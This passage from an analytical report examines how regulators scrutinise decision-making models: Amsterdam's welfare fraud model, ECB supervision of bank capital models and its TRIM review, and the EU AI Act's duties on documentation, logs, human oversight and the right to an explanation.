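The pilot's results stopped Smart Check after the readable design, the impact assessments and several expert reviews had failed to. This supports the view that the law should set limits on errors and unequal treatment and leave developers free to choose their methods. Such a law would also allow an opaque model if it made fewer mistakes than a readable one.

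The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in his 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding its effects. Plausible theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore thinks careful evidence of accuracy in a specific use matters more than an explanation of the mechanism.

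Smart Check never underwent a test as good as a drug trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to treatments and compare the results. Amsterdam could have had Smart Check screen a random half of the applications and caseworkers the other half, without telling investigators who had selected each case. That would have produced far better evidence than the pilot did. But the test would still have relied on the investigators' opinion of each case, whereas a doctor can usually observe whether a patient survived.

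In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) offer another defence of algorithms. They review evidence that people often cannot reliably explain their own decisions, and worry that the law expects more of machines than of humans. The public seems to expect more of machines too. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers.

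Amsterdam's decision to stop the project illustrates this double standard. The city returned to relying on caseworkers, although its own test had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals. By 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Yet weeks before the city stopped the project, its executive had agreed in a reply to the city's audit office that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). If unequal error rates justified stopping the model, they also justified changing how caseworkers select people.

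The argument is weaker as an objection to explanations. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets it out in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, demanding more transparency from it is a mistake. Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise seems doubtful. If neither a caseworker nor a program can explain why an applicant is under investigation, the applicant has reason to complain about both. The first premise concerns opaque AI, so it doesn't apply to Smart Check, which was easier to inspect than a caseworker's hunch.

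Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms than for people in certain situations. The Amsterdam threshold suggests one reason, since a badly chosen threshold affects every applicant in the city, while a caseworker's strange theory about people who frequently move affects only that caseworker's files.

Dutch law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whether a person or an algorithm prepared them. But Meuwese and colleagues explain that many specific duties apply only to formal decisions, and that using an algorithm to select someone for investigation is not a formal decision. An applicant who undergoes a home visit and then receives the benefit may therefore never get a decision that explains the visit.

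### What good results leave out

Suppose an applicant asks why she was investigated, and the city replies that its false-positive rate is only 5% for every group. That figure is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't explain why she was selected. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't fully explain how it works, but the patient can refuse it, and it is meant to help the patient. An investigation is compulsory and mainly protects public money, even if it sometimes also spares the applicant a debt, so the applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation than the patient does.

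A readable model makes it possible to give an answer, but the answer may not be a good one. "You have had three addresses, and people with three addresses more often make mistakes" describes other people's applications. De Zwart doubted that a city should judge anyone on that basis. The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that access to an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to achieve fairness or let people contest decisions. That is partly true of Smart Check. The applicant whose flat appears twice needs to see that entry and have someone correct it. A published curve would help only by showing that the entry mattered.

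Using an unlawful ground is also still unlawful when the model's results are good. Rotterdam's model might have wrongly flagged native and non-native speakers equally often if other features had offset the effect of language. An authority that checked only error rates would then have missed the language variables, which anyone could have found by reading the feature list. But the list alone cannot rule out indirect discrimination. Meuwese and colleagues note that every feature correlates to some extent with a protected characteristic, so an examiner also needs data on groups to judge how strong each correlation is.

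The hardest problem for outcome testing is that some outcomes never become known. In the invented example, the model misses 30 faulty applications in each group. If nobody investigates the people the model did not flag, the city will see only the 70 errors the model found and may believe there were no others. Retraining on those cases would make this worse, because the next model would learn nothing about the errors the first one missed.

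Random checks can help. In Rotterdam, they found some kind of irregularity among about 21% of recipients, compared with about half of the people in the training data. Meuwese and colleagues describe how an expert committee of the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit therefore recommended random samples alongside other ways of selecting people. But in the invented example, checking 100 unflagged applicants at random would find about three or four errors and inconvenience some 96 people who had done nothing wrong.

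For a lender, the equivalent would be to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 100 people with the 17% risk in the report's first example, it should expect about 17 to default, and it would learn whether the rest repay.

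## Bank capital models: supervisors who examine the method

Banks can check many of their forecasts, because they later see which borrowers repay. EU authorities use these results to supervise banks, but they also examine how the banks' models arrive at their forecasts. A large bank may use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs, if a supervisor has approved them. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) sets the conditions for approval, and the European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether to approve the models of the largest banks in the euro area. In June 2024 the banks it supervises used internal models for about 60% of their credit risk-weighted exposure, according to an ECB press release (2025).

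Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank's models estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year and, for many loans, what share of the money owed the bank would then lose. A formula in the CRR turns these estimates into risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The bank needs capital worth at least 8% of that total. Suppose a bank has lent consumers €1 billion and loses 45% of what a borrower owes when that borrower defaults. If its model puts every borrower's default risk at 1%, the formula gives about €458 million of risk-weighted assets and a minimum of €36.6 million in capital. At 2%, the figures are €580 million and €46.4 million. An optimistic model therefore saves the bank money, so the supervisor has good reason not to rely on the bank's own account of the model.

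### What a bank has to show

The ECB sends teams to investigate a bank's models when the bank applies for permission to use them or wants to make a major change. Its *Guide to internal models* explains how it interprets the CRR. The ECB (2026) published the version in force in June. The guide does not add to the law, and a bank may comply in ways other than those the guide calls best practice. The main requirements cover a model from its data to its use in lending.

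**Data.** A default is sometimes a matter of judgement, because an employee can classify borrowers as unlikely to pay before they are seriously late. The ECB expects written guidelines for such judgements and regular checks that employees label similar cases the same way. Amsterdam trained its welfare model on investigators' opinions and would have benefited from such checks. According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), banks also need standards for complete and accurate data and must report on data quality to senior managers. These controls could reveal that a bank matches credit records by name alone, but probably not which applicant has somebody else's missed payment on file.

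**Risk drivers** is the banking term for features. Under the CRR, they must form a reasonable basis for the prediction, and the resulting estimates must be "plausible and intuitive". The ECB infers that a bank needs a stronger justification the more risk drivers it uses, and expects the bank to ask its lending experts whether the drivers make economic sense. The German decision tree that would have approved a loan if the applicant had asked for 38 marks more would have trouble meeting this standard. But the standard could also lead a bank to reject a relationship in the data that is surprising but real.

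A bank's documentation must allow a qualified outsider to understand the model and rebuild it. A 2006 directive, in its *Minimum requirements for IRB Approach*, already required documentation that would let third parties reproduce how a bank had assigned its loans to rating grades. For machine learning, the ECB also wants banks to store the starting values of their random number generators and, in some cases, the order of the training data. The order affects the result when a program learns from one case at a time. For example, if a weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new value, it ends at 0.5 after the values 0 and 1, but at 0.25 after 1 and 0.

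Rebuilding a model shows whether the bank has described it truthfully, but not whether the formula is any good. It would expose a lender that documents one formula and uses another, a mismatch that a single applicant could not detect from a refusal letter.

**Independent validation.** Employees who did not build the model must test it before its first use and every year afterwards. The ECB expects large and complex banks to keep developers and validators in separate units that report to different senior managers. In a small bank, separate staff within one unit may be enough. For machine learning, validators should examine how much the results change with different settings or random numbers, and test the model on data from a period it was not trained on. The ECB is concerned with the stability of the model as a whole, but Freiesleben and colleagues would like lenders to do something similar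 for individual applicants by reporting how many equally good models would have approved them.

**Forecasts and defaults.** Banks must regularly compare the default rates they predicted with those that occurred, a duty quoted in ABI's *Machine learning* (2024), slides from an Italian banking conference. If $n$ borrowers each have a default probability $p$ and default independently, the number of defaults typically varies around $np$ by about

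$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

With 10,000 borrowers, each with a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect 200 defaults, give or take about 14. If 260 default, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 100 borrowers, the bank should expect two defaults, but it will see four or more about one time in seven even if the model is right. These figures assume that borrowers default independently, but a recession hits many of them at once, so one bad year is weak evidence against a model. In its questions and answers on the guide, the ECB (2025) explains that banks should calibrate their estimates to a long-run average, over a period that represents how much default rates are likely to vary.

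Bank employees may override a model by changing the data that go into a rating or the rating that comes out. According to the *Argo Collection* (2025), a review of the guide by the consultancy iason, banks should treat excessive overrides as a possible sign of a weak model, document each one and measure whether human judgement improved the forecasts. Suppose employees downgrade 500 borrowers to whom the model gave a 2% probability of default. If about 10 of them default, the model was right and the downgrades added nothing. Uber could not have tested its reviewers this easily, because a deactivated driver has no later trips that would show whether the fraud accusation was correct.

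A bank must also use the ratings in its own business, for example to approve loans and set prices, and must have done so for three years before it can get permission, according to Management Solutions. This "use test" makes it harder for a bank to show its supervisor an optimistic model while lending on the basis of a more cautious one. As a result, an examination meant to protect the bank's solvency can also affect the loans offered to individuals.

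### What the ECB expects of machine learning

The ECB (2025) added a section on machine learning to the guide in July 2025, and the current version keeps it. The section covers complex models with many parameters and limited explainability. It excludes logistic regression, so it would cover the network with 15,301 parameters but not the toy credit score with four.

A bank has to justify a model's complexity by weighing it against the gain in performance and other benefits, such as more efficient decisions. The ECB sets no minimum gain, so a bank could defend an opaque model that predicts no better than an interpretable one but saves staff time. The bank would still have to meet the other requirements, which become more demanding as the model becomes more complex. Rudin's proposal is stricter and would bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs as well.

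If the relationship between inputs and results is hard to follow, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation methods. These must show how much each risk driver contributes across all predictions, and how much the main ones contribute to each individual prediction. The explanations must be "robust, accurate and actionable". Shapley values could measure these contributions, but a bank would have to document weaknesses such as their dependence on the comparison group. Validators must check at least once a year whether the chosen methods are suitable.

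"Actionable" means something different here than it would to a loan applicant. The ECB's example of an action is an employee overriding the model's result. An explanation can therefore satisfy the ECB without telling the applicant which record to dispute or how to qualify next time.

Everyone who must understand the model also works for the bank or sits on its boards. This group includes developers, validators, auditors, the employees who use the model, senior managers and the board's risk committee. The depth of explanation may vary by role. A director should know enough to manage the risk of relying on the network, but does not need to know how it was trained.

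The ECB also allows models that keep learning while in use, which the Court of Justice barred from air passenger screening. A bank that uses one must justify the choice, monitor the model and prevent it from making major changes automatically. The bank must also notice when many small automatic changes add up to a major one, as they did with the weight of cash payments in the passenger screening example.

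### The European Banking Authority and cautious banks

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for banks across the EU, warned of "black box" models in its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021). It argued that people, including managers at every level, need to understand a model at least in proportion to their involvement and legal responsibility. The ECB later took much the same approach.

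The EBA and the ECB differ somewhat on complexity. According to a summary by the consultancy Zanders, the EBA says banks should avoid unnecessary complexity unless it significantly improves prediction. The ECB's wording gives banks more scope to justify complexity by its other benefits.

Banks and their experts saw practical difficulties. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, a reply to the EBA's consultation, noted that "explainability" has no clear definition and that experts particularly need to understand why a model produced a result when they disagree with it. Testing whether an explanation helps experts who disagree is more useful than asking whether it seems reasonable, since people who already agree with a result have little reason to question it.

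The EBA's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023) found that most banks still used forms of regression in their credit risk capital models. Within credit risk, they used machine learning mainly to decide whom to lend to. The EBA attributed the limited use for capital partly to doubts about whether machine learning could meet the regulatory requirements. Banks that did use it for capital mainly estimated the probability of default, according to Management Solutions' *Follow-up report on Machine Learning for IRB models*.

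Banks were thus more willing to use opaque methods to assess loan applicants than in calculations their supervisor had to approve. This suggests that scrutiny of the method influences which models companies choose. That influence may not always be good, since some banks may have given up more accurate forecasts to avoid a difficult approval. The ECB says it added its section on machine learning because the industry had asked for clarification, and the section may make banks less cautious.

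### Two hundred investigations

The best evidence of what such scrutiny can find comes from the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM). The ECB launched it in 2016, after doubts arose about whether differences between banks' models reflected real differences in risk. It was meant to ensure that the models complied with the law and gave different results only where the risks differed.

| | Result |
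|---|---|
| Duration | 2016 to April 2021, with on-site work from 2017 to 2019 |
| On-site investigations | 200 |
| Banks | 65 |
| Findings | More than 5,000, about a third of them with a material impact |
| Change in risk-weighted assets | About €275 billion more, or 12%, for the models investigated |

The dates and the share of material findings come from an ECB newsletter (2021), and the change in risk-weighted assets from an ECB press release (2021). Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) gives the same €275 billion and 12%. Zanders' *Targeted review of internal models* counts over 5,800 deficiencies, consistent with the ECB's "more than 5,000".

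At the 8% minimum, €275 billion of additional risk-weighted assets requires €22 billion more capital. The ECB attributed the increase to banks holding more risk than they had estimated, and Reuters cites underestimated losses after defaults as an example. But the increase does not measure how wrong the forecasts were, because banks must add a safety margin to estimates they are unsure of. Weak data or poor documentation can therefore raise the requirement even if the original estimate later proves accurate. The review concluded that banks could keep using their models, in some cases under conditions.

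The ECB called the review the largest project its banking supervisors had ever carried out. Even so, they could not examine everything. According to the ECB's project report, there were too many approved models and on-site investigations took too long, so the teams concentrated on the topics most likely to cause unjustified differences between banks.

Supervisors had already approved all of these models, and the banks were supposed to have validated them. The teams still averaged more than 25 findings per investigation. Some were surely minor, but the result is strong evidence that a company's own checks and a single initial approval are not enough.

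### What would help a refused applicant

Bank supervision shows that authorities can examine statistical models in detail and refuse to accept secrecy or complexity as an excuse. Several of its requirements would also work elsewhere at modest cost. An employer or city could store every version of its model, check whether different employees label cases consistently, and have someone other than the developer test the model. If Amsterdam had kept such records, it could have reproduced its split between training and test data.

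Prior approval is harder to extend. The ECB needed about three years for 200 on-site investigations of banks that already employed specialists and kept extensive records. At that pace, 10,000 hiring, welfare and credit models would take 150 years. Data protection authorities are responsible for companies of every kind, and few have teams of statisticians. Examining a small number of models that affect many people, such as SCHUFA's score, would be more realistic.

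Comparing forecasts with defaults also requires an outcome that everyone can eventually observe. A welfare office has only its investigators' opinion of whether an application was faulty. An employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have worked, just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Errors can also harm borrowers without threatening the bank's solvency, which is what capital rules protect. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% risk of default, when half have a true risk of 1% and half have a true risk of 3%. The bank should expect 5 + 15 = 20 defaults, as the model predicts, so comparing the totals would reveal no error. But the safer half may pay too much interest. Validators also test whether a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, and could find this error if something in the data distinguishes the two groups.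 But their purpose is to measure the bank's risk correctly, not to treat each borrower fairly. If the model rated everyone at 3%, the bank would overcharge the safer 500 borrowers but hold more capital than necessary, so a supervisor would have less reason to worry than those borrowers would.

The ECB can take some account of borrowers' rights, because it may consider risks to a bank that arise from breaches of other laws, and it names the GDPR and consumer credit rules as relevant. It also expects that the AI Act could affect capital models through the use test. But it would examine a breach of any of these laws as a risk to the bank. A borrower who wants compensation or a new decision has to go to another authority or a court.

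That borrower would also struggle to use the inspectors' findings, because she could not see them. Banking supervisors are bound by professional secrecy, and the ECB published TRIM's totals rather than a list of each bank's faulty models. Confidentiality makes it easier for banks to open their files, and publishing every weakness could cause unnecessary alarm about a bank's finances. One remedy would be to require supervisors by law to pass findings that affect individuals to the data protection authority, which could order the lender to reassess the refusals without publishing the full report.

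Borrowers had little influence on the standards either. Before the 2025 revision, the ECB held online roundtables with banks instead of a public consultation. That is understandable for rules about bank capital, but using the same process for a similar guide to models that decide about individuals would leave out people like the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, who questioned whether the city should use its model at all.

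## The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems: documents, logs and explanations

The AI Act will require companies that build hiring, welfare and credit scoring systems to keep many of the records that the ECB expects of banks. In most cases the company that built a system also decides whether it complies, because the Act does not require a supervisor to approve the system first. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027.

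### One applicant in eleventh place

Suppose a software company, the provider, sells a program that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. An employer, the deployer, uses it to rank 200 people, and a recruiter interviews the top ten. One applicant gets 71 points and comes eleventh, one point behind the tenth. She wrote on her CV that she has worked as an accountant "since 2019", but the program misread this as a job that ended in 2019 and deducted five points for a long gap. Without that deduction, she would have had an interview.

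Annex III covers programs that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so this one would be high-risk. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before selling the program. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, and signed test reports. An inspector could learn from it that the program penalises gaps in employment. The misreading would appear in the documentation only if the provider had tested CVs worded this way and noticed the failure.

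Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act lists what the logs must at least contain, including the input that led to a match. It has no such list for hiring. A log with the time, the program version and the score of 71 might be enough, although it would not reveal the error. If the log also recorded "last job ended: 2019", anyone with the CV could find the mistake. Provider and employer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so if an applicant complains after eight months, the record of her case may already have been deleted.

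Under Article 13, the provider must make the system "sufficiently transparent" for the employer to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override a result. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The experiments with radiologists and recruiters suggest that even such people miss many errors. In this example, the recruiter opens only the top ten files, so nobody looks at the file with the mistake.

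Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the program agreed with past recruiters nine times out of ten, in which case it would also reproduce their mistakes.

The applicant also has to know that a program ranked her. Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The employer must do this without being asked, but it has to give the explanation under Article 86 only on request.

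| Duty | What an inspector could verify | What the provider may be the only one to know |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Whether it covers every required topic and describes the version in use | Which designs the provider rejected, and which weaknesses it chose not to test |
| Logs (Article 12) | Whether the system records events, and whether rerunning a case gives the recorded score | Which steps it could have recorded but does not |
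| Information for the employer (Article 13) | Whether a recruiter can understand and apply the instructions | Which problems other customers have reported |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether a recruiter can open any file and change its rank | How often reviewers caught errors in the provider's own trials |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Whether the stated figure matches the test reports | How many tests it ran before choosing which to report |
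| Notice to the applicant (Article 26(11)) | Whether the employer sent it | Nothing, since the employer sends it |
| Explanation on request (Article 86) | Whether the letter agrees with the CV, the log and the score | How the model arrived at the score |

### A provider that checks itself

For most systems in Annex III, Article 43 requires "internal control". The provider checks its own quality management, documentation and development process, then declares that the system complies. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that outside assessors review. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses without a new law.

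The ECB's review of models that banks had validated themselves suggests that providers relying on internal control alone are unlikely to find much that they would prefer to overlook.

National market surveillance authorities can look more closely once a system is on the market. For a bank's credit score, the authority will usually be the bank's financial supervisor, which would then have to consider the effect on borrowers as well as on the bank. Article 74 gives an authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. The authority can see the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

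A trained model's weights would be more useful than its code, but Article 74 does not mention them. The Act's procedure for outside assessors of biometric systems does expressly cover the trained model and its parameters. An authority could probably still obtain a hiring program's weights under the EU's general law on product inspections, which lets it demand technical data and access to embedded software.

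That law also allows authorities to acquire a product and test it, which would be the easiest way to find the error in the example. An inspector could submit the same CV twice, once with "since 2019" and once with "2019 to present", and see the score rise from 71 to 76. This test would not require the code or the weights, but the inspector would have to think of trying it, perhaps after the applicant complained.

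Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also see the documentation. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or employer where necessary. This adds a step, but these bodies keep any power other laws give them to question companies directly.

### What the provider does not have to show

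No article of the AI Act requires an interpretable model. The closest is Article 13, which requires the output to be interpretable. A regulator could argue that a neural network that displays only a number, such as "71", fails this requirement, and the provider could respond by adding a post-hoc explanation. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

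The Act also does not require anyone to test whether such explanations are faithful. Suppose the explanation shown to the recruiter is that the applicant scored 71 mainly because she has few qualifications, when the supposed gap lowered her score more. This error would not affect the accuracy figure, because the score is the same whatever reason appears beside it.

A basic test would be easy. The provider could take 1,000 CVs, change the feature that the program names as the main reason in each, and then change every other feature in turn. If the named feature moved the score most in only 600 cases, the program would be naming the wrong main reason for 400 people. The test is crude, since features can act jointly and the result depends on the size of each change. But an authority that saw that result could at least ask why the provider was selling the explanation function.

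### Ranking explanation methods against the Act

Providers have little official guidance on which post-hoc method to choose. The April 2026 study *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* tries to fill this gap with a ranking. The researchers reviewed 30 surveys, which together covered more than 100 methods, and kept the ten methods that appeared in at least ten surveys. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the scores from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers then changed every score after checking the literature.

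A lawyer on the team decided which properties each part of the Act demands. For Article 86, an explanation should name only features that mattered, leave out none that mattered, be similar for similar cases, resist manipulation and be short. The study treats resistance to manipulation as a partial requirement and gives it half weight. It divides each mark by five and averages the results within three groups, which are faithfulness, robustness and brevity:

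$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{a_1+a_2}{2} + \frac{a_3 + 0.5\,a_4}{1.5} + a_5\right)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the five marks in the order above. SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, gets (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80. The table shows the marks for five of the ten methods. DiCE produces counterfactuals, and RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to build a set of rules.

| Method | Names only what mattered | Omits nothing that mattered | Similar for similar cases | Resists manipulation | Short | Score for Article 86 |
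|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also comes first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76), with RuleSHAP second in both.

Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the order of the methods, but the researchers did not vary the marks, which matter more. SHAP's top mark for omitting nothing is generous, because SHAP can give a decisive missed payment a share of zero if the comparison group is unsuitable, as in the points example. If SHAP received 3 instead of 5 for both faithfulness properties, its score would fall to 0.67, level with RuleSHAP and DiCE and slightly behind Anchors. The ranking therefore supports avoiding LIME more strongly than it supports choosing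 SHAP.

According to the study, a high score does not prove compliance, and tests on real systems remain future work. The study also excludes models that are interpretable by design, so a provider cannot use it to compare SHAP on a neural network with a plain points table. For the applicant in eleventh place, even an exact Shapley value would be useful only if it came with the information the program had taken from her CV. She would know what to dispute if she saw "employment gap since 2019: −5", but not if she saw only "employment gap: −5".

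### The employer owes the explanation, but the provider has the knowledge

Article 86 requires the employer to explain the decision, though the employer may have seen only the scores. The employer can easily describe the program's role, but the "main elements of the decision" are harder to explain. If they include the reasons for the score, the employer depends on whatever the provider built into the program.

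The article's history probably explains this mismatch. The Commission's original proposal set requirements for companies but gave no rights to the people affected, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). The right to an explanation appeared in the version that Parliament approved in March 2024. Legislators had added it to a law that resembles product safety rules, in which most technical duties fall on the manufacturer.

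In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated the score as the decision. That approach does not fit Article 86, which covers a decision "taken by the deployer", so the applicant can ask only the employer for an explanation.

The GDPR handles this better in one respect, because it requires a company that processes data on an employer's behalf to agree by contract to help the employer answer people's requests under it. The AI Act has no comparable rule for explanations, so the employer has to negotiate for that help. A sensible contract would require the program to display the facts it extracted from each CV and their effect on the score, and would set a deadline for the provider to answer questions about a case. A large employer can insist on such terms, but a firm with ten employees will probably have to accept whatever the provider offers.

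### Unfinished standards and guidelines

Harmonised standards should eventually specify in more detail what a log or a set of instructions must contain. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The two organisations missed the deadlines of April and August 2025, according to a briefing for the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026).

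Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard, which concerns quality management, on 19 October 2026. Following it could show that a provider has orderly procedures for testing and approving its program, but not that the program gives true reasons for a score.

The more relevant standards are still drafts. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed those on logging, transparency and human oversight as under development. The logging draft, part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May. It could determine whether a hiring program has to record what it read from a CV. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the areas for which the Commission requested standards. They include logging,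 human oversight and information for users, but explanations are not a separate area. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a specification on explainability in 2025, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

The public has seen little of this work. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. Words such as "sufficiently transparent" leave so much open that whoever writes the standard will largely decide how much a recruiter gets to see.

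The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are late too. They were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission said it needed more time to provide legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and consulted on it until 23 June, but no final version appeared to be available by early December.

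The draft makes the provider's stated purpose decisive, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains. A provider that describes its program as a tool for storing CVs may keep it off the list if the description is honest. The draft also counts several programs as a single system when their combined output materially influences the decision, so a provider cannot then avoid the list by having one program read the CVs, another score them and a third draw up the shortlist.

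The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 86. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written for Austria's social affairs ministry, has a chapter on how employers can respond to a request, but the manual does not bind any authority or court.

### Sixteen more months

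The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the requirements for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay: the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Both had made compliance more expensive than expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. That is a fair reason to delay the logging duty, since a provider could redesign its program and then find that the standard requires different records. It is a much weaker reason to delay the notice to applicants, which the amendment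 also postpones, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell people that software ranked them.

The legislators chose fixed dates for the new deadlines, which do not depend on the standards being ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. Companies should therefore not count on another extension. If the draft standards are still unfinished in late 2027, providers will face the same uncertainty.

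Before the vote, critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* warned that postponement could weaken the law at a critical moment. Their best argument concerns Article 111, which exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to each type and model, not to each copy, so if the provider in the example sells its first copy in November 2027, an employer who buys the same program in 2029 also gets an exempt system. The delay gives providers 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption.

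The exemption also discourages improvement. A credit bureau that simplified its score in 2028, as SCHUFA did in 2026, would presumably bring the score under the Act, while a competitor that kept its unreadable formula would remain exempt. It is unclear from the text whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. If it does, many exemptions will end quickly, because developers often retrain models to keep them accurate.

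Older systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. That date appears in the paragraph on older systems, although Cooley's table gives it for all systems meant for public authorities. A welfare model that a city first puts into use in 2028 would therefore have to comply from the start.

### Is the right to an explanation in force?

The final text postpones only three sections of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated version marks amended passages and shows none in Article 86.

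An applicant could argue that she can already use the right, because Article 86 covers systems "listed in Annex III" and the annex has not been postponed. But Annex III describes its contents as the high-risk systems referred to in Article 6(2), which is in a postponed section. The Commission's draft guidelines also say that Article 6(2) does not apply until December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

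Article 43 supports the same conclusion. It is in Section 5 of Chapter III, which the amendment did not postpone either. If high-risk systems already existed in law, their providers would now have to certify that the systems meet requirements that do not yet apply. The more convincing reading is that Article 86 has been in force since August 2026 but has no systems to apply to until 2 December 2027. Even then, an employer using an older, unchanged program would not have to give an explanation, because Article 111 exempts deployers as well as providers.

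Until then, the applicant in eleventh place may have a stronger claim under the GDPR. The recruiter never opened her file, so the program's ranking alone excluded her. The employer would say that the recruiter made the decision, but under the SCHUFA ruling she could argue that the employer drew strongly on the score and that her rejection was an automated decision. If that argument succeeded, she would be entitled to an explanation now.

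### Questions from Sofia

The Sofia District Court has already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in two disputes, neither of which fits the article well. In the first, a mobile phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covers the company's automatic fee calculation, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The 17 questions, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), include whether a customer may learn which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice, and whether a court may demand the source code. But Annex III does not list billing software, so Article 86 would probably not help this customer even after December 2027.

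The same court sent a second request in the same dispute. The Court of Justice dismissed it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

The other dispute, Case C-245/25, is between two insurers. A court expert prepared a report using software they had adapted but not written. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, the Sofia court asks whether the expert need only check the result against professional experience, or whether Article 86 requires a full account of the algorithm. If the Court required a full account, experts could hardly use commercial software, because its makers would not disclose enough. If it required only the disclosure that the software licence allows, the software company would in effect decide how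 much the parties learn. An employer that buys its hiring software has the same problem.

The article's wording fits this case badly too. Annex III covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf to interpret facts and law. An expert's calculation software may fall outside that description, and the expert does not take the decision. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, concluded in May that neither dispute could succeed under Article 86 yet, and that both had problems beyond timing.

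The Sofia court also asks whether a national court may seek an interpretation of EU rules that are in force but not yet applicable. If the Court of Justice says yes, employers could learn how much they must explain before the first request arrives. Otherwise, the first useful ruling will probably come from a dispute about a system sold or redesigned after 2 December 2027.

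## Language models as decision-makers: stated reasons and actual computation

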